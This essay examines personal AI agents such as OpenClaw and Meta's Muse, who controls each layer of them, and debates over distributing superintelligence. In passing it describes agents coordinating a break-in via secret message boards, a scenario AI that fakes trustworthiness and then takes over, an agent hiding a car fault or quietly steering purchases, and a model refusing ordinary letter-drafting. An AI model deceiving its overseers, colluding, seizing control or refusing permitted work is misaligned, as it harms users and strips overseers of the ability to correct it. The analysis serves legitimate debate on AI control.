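# Personal superintelligence: AI extensions of the individual and who would control them

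## What a personal AI extension is and which parts can be controlled

A personal AI extension is an AI agent that works for one person over the long term, has access to that person's data and accounts, and adds to what the person can know and do. An agent here is an AI model run in a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as sending mail or buying something. The person is the user, and the company that trains the model or runs the agent is the supplier. Early versions exist. OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines, appeared in November 2025. Meta launched Muse, an agent it runs for its users, in September 2026.

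Neither is a superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. But Meta calls Muse a first step towards "personal superintelligence", and the prospect of one such system per person has started an argument about who should have them and who would control them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that each person stays in control of their Muse. That promise is hard to assess because an extension has several parts, and the user holds only some of them.

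An extension differs from an ordinary tool mainly in how long it stays with the user and how much it knows about them. People use a translation program for one job and then close it. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a work trip that conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting the user promised weeks ago to attend. A persistent agent would look for a later departure before changing the calendar, and would raise the conflict with the user if neither date could move. An assistant that handles each task separately can easily miss the promise.

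It also differs from an enhancement of the body or brain. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller reserve "enhancement" for interventions that raise a person's functioning above the normal range or add a capacity that other people lack. A calculator is usually thought to do neither, because it gives its owner the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller use a wider term, "intellectual augmentation", for anything that improves decisions and mental performance, whether or not the person changes. Today's extensions fit the wider term. A user who loses one is roughly who they were before they had it, or slightly worse off if they have let a skill lapse.

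### Where the idea comes from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) considered "extension" too weak a word for the closer partnership he wanted between people and computers. He applied the phrase "mechanically extended man" to older systems in which the human operator supplied the initiative and direction, and the machine extended the operator's arm or eye. To see where a computer would help, he logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding figures, converting them to comparable units and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that he was the only subject. Based on this log, he proposed that people set the goals and judge the results, while machines do the clerical work in between.

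He added that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. Present agents have already moved slightly in that direction. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, describes OpenClaw as designed to act on what it knows of the user's life without waiting for a command.

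Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science, later coined the word "exocortex". In a comment under the blog post *Found Words* (2005), he said he coined it in October or November 1998 and that other people had coined it too. *Origins of the Term Exocortex* (Houston, 2025) gives late 1999 instead. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* then popularized the term. As Houston originally defined it, an exocortex has to help regulate thought by tracking the person's mental state, steering attention and correcting faulty reasoning as it happens. In his view, no existing implant or AI system does this yet. A personal AI extension does not have to meet this definition.

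In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears of the same exhibition, remembers the address, and walks there. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, and that the notebook's location outside his skull is not by itself a reason to treat the two cases differently.

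They name four features that make Otto's case a strong one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They call the fourth arguable, because people may acquire beliefs without ever having endorsed them, through subliminal perception for instance.

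An agent's memory meets some of these conditions better than others. It meets the first two easily, because a phone is always at hand and an answer takes seconds. Whether it meets the third depends on whether the user trusts the answer automatically, which is hard to do while supervising the agent. It doesn't meet the fourth as Otto's notebook does, because Otto wrote every line himself, while an agent can accumulate memories that nobody has looked at and agreed to. For example, the OpenClaw project's documentation describes a silent step that prompts the model to save anything worth keeping before the program condenses a long conversation. Meta advertises that Muse can act on a detail the person mentioned only once.

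Unlike a notebook, an agent also reasons. Clark and Chalmers allow that a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs, so they would probably not see this as an objection. Chalmers went further in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, writing that parts of his iPhone had become parts of him. Erler and Müller imagine a man, Theodore, who accepts his AI adviser's moral advice every time without hesitating. If the extended-mind thesis holds, Theodore is doing the moral reasoning himself whenever the device does it. They consider this a vulnerable defence of such devices because it depends on a contested thesis.

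If the extended mind thesis is right, tampering with someone's agent may be morally close to tampering with the person. Clark and Chalmers draw this conclusion about a person's surroundings in general. Even if the thesis is wrong, anyone who can write in Otto's notebook can influence where he goes. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who is identical from the skin inwards, but whose notebook says the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks to 51st Street.

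### Six layers

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote OpenClaw and published it as open-source code, which anyone may read and change. In February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. OpenClaw runs on the user's own devices, and the user communicates with it through chat apps. According to Krebs on Security, it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life.

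Muse requires less of its users. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it runs on a virtual machine (a self-contained computer simulated inside a larger one) in Meta's cloud and works through a browser that the user can watch. It has a free tier and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

Both systems, and any likely successor, come apart into the same six layers:

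1. The model is the trained network that reads what it receives and chooses the next step.
2. The computer is the machine on which the agent runs and keeps its files. The model may run somewhere else.
3. The agent program passes text to the model, carries out the steps the model chooses, wakes it on a schedule, and holds back the actions that need the user's approval.
4. Persistent state is what the agent keeps between sessions: its memories, its instructions about who it is, and its added skills.
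5. Passwords and tools let the agent act in the user's name at a bank, a shop or a mail service.
6. The interface is whatever carries words and pictures between agent and user, such as a phone, a pair of glasses or, some day, an implant.

Other papers divide these systems differently. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for AI agents, identifies five main components in OpenClaw, with the persistent state and the credential store as sub-components. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists a different set of five and notes that the components determine where the trust boundaries lie. Both schemes describe the software's internal structure. An analysis of control should treat the model, the computer and the interface as separate parts, because they often belong to someone other than the user.

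Suppose a user types "sell my car" into WhatsApp. Getting a better price for a car is one of the tasks Meta lists for Muse. In the usual OpenClaw setup, the message passes through the messaging company's servers to the gateway, the part of the agent program that runs all day. The program adds much more text before the model sees the message. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* documentation, it loads several plain-text files at the start of a session: operating instructions, persona and tone, the user's preferences and relationships and, in private conversations, long-term memories. If a note from the spring records that the user needs the car until a house move in June, the model reads that along with the request.

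The program then sends the bundle to the model. If the user rents the model, the bundle leaves the house for the model company's servers. The model returns a first step, such as checking what cars of the same make and mileage are selling for. The program does this in a browser, sends the results back to the model, and requests the next step. It repeats this process until there is a draft advertisement.

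The agent needs a marketplace login to post the listing, and OpenClaw stores logins separately from the memory files. Offers arrive over the following days. The computer has to stay on during this time because OpenClaw's scheduled jobs run inside the gateway and stop when it stops. When a serious offer comes in, the approval settings determine whether the agent may accept it or must ask the user first. In this case the question appears on the user's phone, and the user says yes. The agent then records the sale in that day's memory file so that it won't offer to renew the insurance next year.

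Each layer gave someone some control over that sale. The model's developer shaped how hard it bargains. Whoever runs the computer could have shut it down partway through the sale, and whoever sets the approval rules decided whether the user heard about the offer before or after the AI accepted it. A changed line in the memory file could have lowered the reserve price, much as with Otto's twin, and the marketplace could have closed the account.

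A user knows only what the interface shows, even though it looks like the most innocent layer. In *Self-building technologies*, Kammerer imagines a woman who, for her own reasons, has her glasses subtly alter the faces she sees. He also recounts a story by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in which a company rents artificial eyes to a blind girl at a low price, in exchange for some control over what she sees. At first the eyes only make the logos of the company's partners stand out, but each update changes more, until the company has far more power over her than her parents expected. Both cases are fictional, but Meta says Muse will come to its AI glasses soon.

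A brain implant would be an even closer interface. Erler and Müller reviewed the field in about 2022. Implanted electrodes read brain activity more finely than a headset can, but they require surgery and risk infection, bleeding and brain damage. By then, brain–computer interfaces had let paralysed people in research studies control tablets, wheelchairs, speech synthesisers and robotic limbs by thought. Devices that also send signals into the brain were still in research and development. Outside medicine, the products were mostly headsets that claim to measure attention, and critics doubted their reliability. Elon Musk had spoken of implants that would lead to superhuman intelligence but had given little detail on how. In November 2025, Houston still did not count any implant as an exocortex. An implant would replace only the sixth layer, so someone would still have to train the model, run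 the computer and keep the memories. A device that writes to the brain would also give whoever controls the interface more power than any phone does.

### Who holds each layer

The answers depend on the arrangement. The table compares a hosted agent, the usual OpenClaw setup with a rented model, and OpenClaw with an open-weight model. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

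| Layer | Hosted by a company (Muse) | Self-run, rented model (usual OpenClaw setup) | Self-run, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Meta | A model company; the user can switch to another | The user has a copy; its developer chose the training |
| Computer | Meta | The user or a hosting company; the model company runs the model | The user or a hosting company |
| Agent program | Meta | The user, running code that the OpenClaw project maintains | The user, running code that the OpenClaw project maintains |
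| Persistent state | On Meta's machines; the user can tell Muse to forget things | The user's files, parts of which go to the model company with each request | The user's files |
| Passwords and tools | Storage on Meta's machines; the user grants and withdraws access; outside services can refuse | The user's store; outside services can refuse | The user's store; outside services can refuse |
| Interface | Meta's app or WhatsApp, which Meta also owns | Usually a messaging company | Usually a messaging company; a local terminal avoids one |

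Meta's promise of control is accurate for one layer in the first column and part of another. Users decide which apps Muse connects to, and whether it may only read their mail or also send it. They can disconnect a service or tell Muse to forget something. They do not decide how Meta trains the model or when Meta changes the program. They also cannot take the model elsewhere. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model behind Muse is proprietary, unlike Meta's earlier Llama models. At the launch, Meta also announced a private mode for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. That would stop Meta from reading the state, but Meta would still choose the model and program.

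The second column does not describe full ownership. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent's state is local, but outside services still see what the user sends them, and a request to a rented model can include private memories. The user can also switch providers. OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, MiniMax and others, and a user can change models in the middle of a session. A model company can refuse a request or withdraw a model, but the user keeps the memory files, and the next model reads them.

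A "self-run" agent can also run on rented hardware instead of a machine in the user's house. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a research group that runs its agents on virtual machines rented from the hosting company Fly.io. The researchers write the files that define each agent, and Fly.io owns the hardware.

Users have the most control with an open-weight model, because no company can take back a copy already on their disk. But that control is incomplete, because the developer shaped the model's behavior in training, and a user who dislikes it has to retrain the model or find another. Messages sent through WhatsApp or Telegram still pass through those companies' servers, even if the rest of the setup is private. Under all three arrangements, the bank also keeps some control over what happens to the user's money because it holds the account.

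Holding a layer only means having the power to inspect and change it. OpenClaw users can open their agent's memory in any text editor, but they may never do so, and an owner who never reads the file controls it only in a weak sense.

### What present agents do, and what "superintelligent" would add

According to their makers, the personal agents of late 2026 work for days with little attention from the user. Muse opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates, and keeps going after the user closes the app. OpenClaw manages inboxes, runs programs, and divides large jobs among sub-agents, each working in its own session.

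Wu and colleagues grade such systems by how much the user hands over:

- At L0 the agent automates fragments of a job and the user does the rest.
- At L1 it runs longer workflows while the user steers the main decisions.
- At L2 it makes the routine decisions itself and people step in at a few checkpoints.
- At L3 it handles a whole delegated domain and people audit the results afterwards.

One agent can sit at different levels in different parts of a user's life. In November 2026 Wu and colleagues judged, without test results, that Muse, OpenAI's dots, Grok Bot and a product called Cue were in transition from L1 to L2. This placement doesn't measure what the models can do, because the level an agent reaches is partly a setting in the agent program. Muse, for example, asks before it sends an email because Meta designed it to ask.

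They also propose a score for progress, the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP, where U = tanh((V − C)/s)

V is the value the agent delivers, C is what it costs to run, and s is a scale chosen for the task. The tanh function keeps the net value between −1 and 1. P is the burden of human oversight, measured against doing the job without an agent, and λ sets how heavily that burden counts. Counting oversight is sensible, because an agent that saves an hour of work but takes an hour to supervise saves its user no time. But U can never exceed 1 and P has no upper limit, so once λP reaches 1 the score is negative however valuable the result. An agent that made its user rich under close supervision could score below one that did nothing and needed no oversight, which would score zero. This is an awkward property in a measure for very capable agents, where close supervision may be well worth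 the effort.

Superintelligence would mostly add breadth. Erler and Müller quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Machines have long had superhuman skill in single domains, such as chess, where Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Meta, which calls Muse a first step towards personal superintelligence, uses the word for a product line as much as for a threshold of ability.

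When selling the car, a present-day agent does roughly what a tireless, well-informed assistant would do, and its user can usually tell whether the advertisement is sensible and the price fair. A superintelligent agent would out-negotiate any human buyer. It might also conclude that selling was a mistake, for reasons its user could not follow. It would still run on a computer, read stored memories and spend money through somebody's account, so the evidence from OpenClaw and Muse about who holds each layer should still apply reasonably well. Evidence about how well users check their agents' work will apply much less well, because users need to understand the work to check it.

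Control of the second layer is the most likely to change. Owning a copy of a model is of little use without hardware that can run it. If a superintelligent model needs far more hardware than a household can buy, the right-hand column of the table would include only those who can rent or build a data centre. Licklider faced the same constraint in 1960. A large computer was too fast and too costly to be used for thinking by one person alone, so he expected many users to connect to "thinking centers" over leased lines and split the cost. Muse, which runs on its virtual machine in Meta's cloud, is fairly close to what he expected.

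## The case for giving everyone a superintelligent agent

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, is the most prominent advocate of giving every person a superintelligent agent. He outlined the idea in a short Meta letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He contrasted his plan with that of others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a dole.

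The letter contained little argument. Zuckerberg made the case a year later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words dated 10 August 2026. Jeremy Daly, a consultant who builds memory systems for agents, complains in a hostile reply, *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, that Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" more than fifty times without defining it. Without a definition, Zuckerberg's forecast that superintelligence will arrive within a few years is hard to test. The omission matters less for his argument about who should have it, which works well enough with the strict meaning of the word.

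Zuckerberg had also become more willing to publish models. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a hint that the company might scale back. In the 2026 essay he promised to resume open-sourcing models. According to Fortune (2026), Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a new open model that can run on a personal computer, on the same day.

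### The balance-of-power argument

The reasoning in the essay comes to this:

1. People value different things and would make different trade-offs. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
2. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in markets and democracies.
3. Those checks fail when one party is far more powerful than the rest, whether that party is a company, a government or an AI.
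4. Superintelligence would give that much power to anyone who held it alone.
5. The safest course is therefore to spread it as widely as possible, through agents that each serve one person's goals.

The argument appeals mainly because it does not rely on anyone being good. A plan to build one benevolent superintelligence needs builders who have good values and can put them into the machine. Zuckerberg wants a system that works with people as they are, and he points out that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has a poor record. He also thinks that big advances rarely come from established institutions alone. His examples include the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop and believed people could fly.

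The claim about values supports less than he wants it to, because eight billion agents could not satisfy everybody any more than one AI could. If one neighbour wants a party until two in the morning and the other wants silence from ten, a law, a court or a payment still has to settle the matter, even if each has an agent. Those institutions may well be the right place to resolve such conflicts, but they would have to cope with superintelligent agents on both sides. A single system that could not please everyone might also still respect a minimum that nearly everyone shares, such as not killing people.

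### One holder or everyone

Zuckerberg offers three thought experiments to show that a capability which is dangerous in one pair of hands is safe in everyone's.

A superintelligent lawyer that worked for a single person could win them cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, the advantage would cancel out, and Zuckerberg expects justice would become fairer and more efficient than it is now, when one side often has more skill and money. Daly replies that AI lawyers could file endless motions and demands for documents, so that both sides spend more and the same side wins. He is probably too pessimistic about who wins, since a tenant who now faces a landlord's lawyer alone would surely do better with an equal one. But courts have a limited number of judges, so the extra filings would slow cases and help whichever side gains from delay.

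Zuckerberg makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to harden and update every system. Equally skilled attackers and defenders are less evenly matched here, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired fault, while a defender has to repair them all. The result depends on how fast defenders make the repairs. Zuckerberg cites the record of widely used open-source software, which he says has proved more secure because more people look for its faults. He also says that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on open models to patch its systems after a recent security incident.

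Finally, a single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if every business had it, the economy would be livelier and prosperity more widespread. This is the best of the three examples because it doesn't depend on rivals cancelling each other out, since customers gain from a better drug whoever invents it. Still, a market trader and a multinational with the same model would differ in capital, customers and computing power. Meta plans to auction computing power to those who want more than the free version provides.

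All three examples compare access for a single holder with access for everyone. PPC Land, a news site on online advertising, notes that Zuckerberg does not discuss the state in between, where access is broad but unequal. That state is the most likely one, and his own proposals would produce it. He wants the police and the military to have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, more advanced models. He also wants labs to give the US government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that it can protect critical systems before the public gets the finished version. These precautions may be sensible, but they require somebody to decide who counts as a defender and how large a lead defenders should have, and the thought experiments don't help with either decision.

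### Alignment to the person

Developers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue its intended goals and values. Zuckerberg writes that most labs treat it as a way to enforce one central set of values. He cites a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it judged standardized testing unethical. He would instead define alignment as making sure an agent shares its user's goals and values, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

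On this definition, the agent should help write the school's letter and help a parent who wants to campaign against the tests, but it should not help either of them forge the results. The change makes the agent's behaviour depend much less on the developer's moral preferences, which suits a tool that people use for their own affairs. Someone still has to set the limits centrally. At Meta, the board of directors is to approve the safety criteria for releases, although critics doubt its independence from Zuckerberg.

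The definition also doesn't solve the technical problem of training an agent to serve Maria's goals and checking whether it does. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a matter of how power is distributed, when the more basic question is whether people can control the systems at all. He wrote just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had coordinated a break-in through secret message boards. In that case, the developer lost control of agents inside its own testing environment, though no company had monopolized anything.

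### If one system improves itself

Zuckerberg concedes that the balance could fail. Once AI systems can improve themselves without human help (recursive self-improvement), any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. A system that worked on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could then have more intelligence than everyone else's systems combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers.

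That fraction is easy to work out. Suppose the system has a share f of the world's computing power and uses it k times as efficiently as everyone else. Its share of the effective total is

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

With k = 100, this passes one half when f is about 1 per cent.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive at AI self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. In September 2026 he wrote that Meta had made this commitment and that other labs could do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

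Giving people a majority of computing power is not enough by itself. If 80 per cent of the world's computing power serves people and 20 per cent goes to a self-improving system that alone has the hundredfold gain, that system has 96 per cent of the effective total. The remedy works only if the gains quickly reach the other 80 per cent. Zuckerberg gives some reason to expect this when he writes that competitors copy innovations within months. But he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and a self-improving system might do a great deal in that time.

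Every leading lab would also have to keep the commitment, because by Zuckerberg's own reasoning a lab that broke it would pull ahead. That seems to support an agreement between labs, but he distanced himself from one when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his view that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to set a safe pace for itself.

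Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was less confident. In a post on X reported in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of either fully unconstrained self-improvement or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. Giving each user a separate system of this kind would not obviously make the systems easier to control.

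### Buterin on defence

Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also fears a single dominant AI, and he says more than Zuckerberg about how everyone else might resist one. He favours "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without making attacks easier. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) gives examples ranging from better vaccine platforms to resilient communications such as the satellite network Starlink.

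Buterin applied the idea to superintelligence in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an American lab and the US government trust an AI that does not share their goals. The AI gains control of the world and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

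Buterin objects that in this story the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Such defences could be useful without guaranteeing victory, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

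One argument for personal agents is that they could defend people against persuasion. Buterin wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and is "explicitly loyal to them", so that it can warn them of manipulation. An AI slightly less capable than the system trying to persuade the user might be enough. He gives the early example of a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone.

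Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic mainly if one actor gets far ahead of the rest, so a single dominant AI is a source of danger even if well-meaning people built it. This is close to Zuckerberg's central claim, but the two men favour very different policies. Buterin thinks slowing superintelligence down is still good, suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and considers the race to beat China a growing risk. Zuckerberg thinks delaying American releases by even a month could endanger America's lead. So a person can accept the balance-of-power argument and still reject much of Meta's programme.

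Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one AI hegemon is not the only path forward, but disagrees with him about loyalty. In the scenario's darker ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody has a trustworthy analyst to give people. Abram Demski, another commenter, adds that even if there were hundreds of AI companies, they would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Tom Davidson is more hopeful. He argues that building factories and weapons takes years, so a lab with a trustworthy AI could still mount a defence if it were six months behind.

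Davidson may be right about the delay, but he assumes that at least one lab has made a loyal AI. If none has, handing out more copies doesn't help, because each person's AI would have the same fault as the AI it is meant to guard against.

### Krier on bargaining

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes what billions of loyal agents might do. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator. In practice, finding each other, agreeing terms and enforcing them usually costs more than the deal is worth, so governments impose blunt rules. Krier expects personal agents to make bargaining cheap enough that many of these deals become possible.

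On a street where a child has asthma, the family's agent could set a high price for diesel trucks to drive through. A delivery truck's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour and pick the cheaper option. If a neighbour went into labour and needed the fastest route to the hospital, the agents on the street would drop their prices and clear the road. A ban on trucks would stop essential and trivial journeys alike.

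Bargaining is harder when a developer needs every homeowner's consent to put up an ugly building, because each homeowner could demand a fortune. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every homeowner receives the same payment. He thinks honesty is then each homeowner's best strategy, because asking for too much risks losing the deal and doesn't raise their own payment.

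That isn't true of every homeowner. Suppose three would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000. The lowest common price all three would accept is $50,000, so the developer pays $150,000. If the third claims to need $60,000, everyone gets $60,000 as long as the developer is willing to pay $180,000. The person with the highest figure therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Krier proposes a further safeguard, a regular tax on the value people claim. But the problem lies in the rules and incentives, and more intelligent agents would presumably be better at exploiting a weak rule.

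Krier acknowledges two other limits. First, bargaining needs a starting point, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and that choice affects who ends up richer. A poor farmer might sell a right cheaply to a factory because he needs the cash. Krier leaves the choice to existing law and democratic politics. Second, some actions should have no price. His agents can do little about someone who wants to release a pathogen, so the state has to forbid such acts. He pictures control as a set of nested dolls, with the law on the outside, the provider's terms inside it and the user's wishes at the core. Zuckerberg's "legal and safety boundaries" are similar, but Krier is clearer about who sets which.

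Loyal agents might still do badly as a group. Krier later co-wrote a paper arguing that general intelligence might first emerge from groups of agents that each lack it, and that safeguards should account for this (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued*, 2025). Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes the possibility that several well-aligned systems fail catastrophically to reach a bargain.

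### Weyl's dissent

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies and religions, which can do things that no individual can. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that separating digital systems from people makes the systems dangerous, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable, and less useful, because they are no longer part of how people work together.

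This is not persuasive as a definition. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. Nick Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group. But Weyl also makes a claim about design, which holds whether or not corporations count as superintelligent.

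Weyl argues that groups can act together only if they have common knowledge, meaning that each member knows something, knows that the others know it, and knows that they know he knows it. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing happens until a child laughs in public. Weyl thinks social media has eroded common knowledge. As a partial remedy, he recommends tools like Polis, used in Taiwan, which groups people by opinion and shows where the groups agree. The Columbia Data Science Institute reports a similar lecture from December 2025, in which he proposed labelling posts with the communities that endorse or reject them.

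A personal agent could make this problem worse. If each person's agent picks their news and drafts their messages to suit them, people may be better informed individually but not know what their neighbours have been told. Krier's prices would help a little. A truck driver whose agent quotes him a high fee would learn that somebody on the street objects to diesel fumes, but not why, and the residents wouldn't learn that they all object. Neither Zuckerberg nor Krier rules out agents that also serve groups, and Krier's homeowners form a club, so Weyl's point is better read as a requirement for how personal agents are designed than as a reason to withhold them.

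### Would wide adoption show that alignment is solved?

Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust agents with sensitive tasks if the agents act against their interests, so billions of people will adopt them only if alignment is solved. He infers that if billions are "using and scrutinizing" such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests", and that this should be enough to establish the balance of power.

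Daly calls this argument circular. Billions of people used Facebook, he writes, and "Adoption only proves adoption." The inference is valid, but it assumes that people adopt only aligned agents. People adopt agents that seem trustworthy, and a misaligned agent can seem trustworthy. Adoption is evidence of alignment only to the extent that people are less likely to adopt misaligned agents than aligned ones.

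The best reply relies on "scrutinizing" and competition. Krier expects users to identify agents that exploit them and quickly leave for better ones, if switching costs are near zero. Zuckerberg made the same point in September 2026, writing that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*). This is convincing for many faults. An agent that books the wrong flights or forwards private mail will lose customers, and billions of users will run into rare faults that no laboratory test would have found.

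Other faults would persist. An agent might steer its users to hotels that cost 3 per cent more than equally good ones, and no single traveller would notice. Or, while selling the car from the earlier example, it might hide a fault in the gearbox, which would harm the buyer but may please the user. The AI in *AI 2027* is worse still, because it keeps its makers' trust until it no longer needs that trust. No number of people watching such a system's behaviour would expose it in time.

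A personal extension is also harder to switch away from than most products, because it has spent years learning about its user. Someone who leaves Muse cannot take the model along. Krier says the hardest part of his scheme is designing an agent that is aligned to its user and showing that it is. Mass adoption would be decent evidence that agents carry out everyday tasks as their users wish, but weak evidence about anything users cannot check. A superintelligent agent would do far more that users cannot check than Muse does.

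### Are there only two choices?

In his essay, Zuckerberg asks whether superintelligence will be restricted to a few institutions or become a tool for everyone. Daly calls this a false choice and lists measures that need no central AI: independent audits, liability for harm, rules for high-risk uses, public funding of research, and proof that a system works before schools and hospitals adopt it. Kokotajlo, who has little faith in mass distribution, wants international coordination to regulate development. He says this would be "one hegemon" only in the loose sense that the UN Security Council is one.

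Zuckerberg's own proposals also fall between the two poles. He would give the government early access to new models and "potentially some period of advantage" in using them, and he acknowledges that a lab with a longer lead might spend more time on new risks.

He defends the sharp choice by arguing that restricting what individuals can use leads towards centralization. This is partly right, because whoever vets the users gains power over them. If the system could do nearly all intellectual work, the vetter would have power over who may compete in almost any trade. But restrictions do not always end in monopoly. Many countries require a prescription for dangerous drugs and still have thousands of competing pharmacies.

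Newton objects in Platformer that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm from which society cannot recover by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg writes that labs should keep reducing biological risk, that governments should control dangerous materials, and that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear. The case against a monopoly on superintelligence is not a reason to wait for those examples. Someone who accepts it could still support releasing an agent that can do almost anything for its user while withholding, temporarily or permanently, the few abilities that could kill a great many people.

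## The case for owning the agent outright

Muse gives people access to an agent that Meta runs. Some people who share Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power think access is not enough. A company that runs the agent can raise the price, change how the agent behaves or close the account, and the user can only accept this or leave. On this view, people control an agent only if they own it, including its memory, its program, the computer it runs on and, if possible, a copy of the model.

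### What a supplier could do with the records

An agent is useful because it knows its user, and the same knowledge would help anyone who wanted to influence that user.

Suppose a supplier trains a model on one woman's messages, notes, purchases and meeting transcripts until it answers questions much as she would. It might do so even on subjects she has never written about, because it has learned how she reasons. Her agent could use the model to draft replies that she barely needs to edit. But the supplier could also test fifty versions of an offer on the model and send her the one it predicts she would accept. She would have no way of noticing. She also couldn't undo the training by deleting her records.

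How well this would work is uncertain, because a model could predict her writing well and still be poor at working out what would change her mind. Ownership would protect only her private records, since anyone can train a model on what she has published. Still, a more capable model should need fewer records to imitate her well, so the worry grows as models improve. If she held the agent herself, the same knowledge of her could help it protect her from manipulation, as Buterin wants, for instance by removing from her news feed whatever seems designed to keep her scrolling.

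### One supplier for everyone

Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital rights group, replied to Zuckerberg's essay on the day it appeared. Matt Lane, its senior policy counsel, agreed with him about open models and the dangers of centralization. He said people need capable open systems, partly to recognize when somebody is using AI to profile or cheat them. But he also said that if everyone who uses AI runs a system designed by Meta, "then we will have lost", even if it is fully open source.

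Lane suspects that Meta is copying Google's Android strategy of giving the software away, winning the market, and then adding parts that only the company controls. Some evidence supports this guess about Meta's motives. In October 2026 Meta published open code for building gadgets that work with Muse, but each gadget still needs a token from Meta (Liu, Liu and Zhang, *nanoMuse*, 2026).

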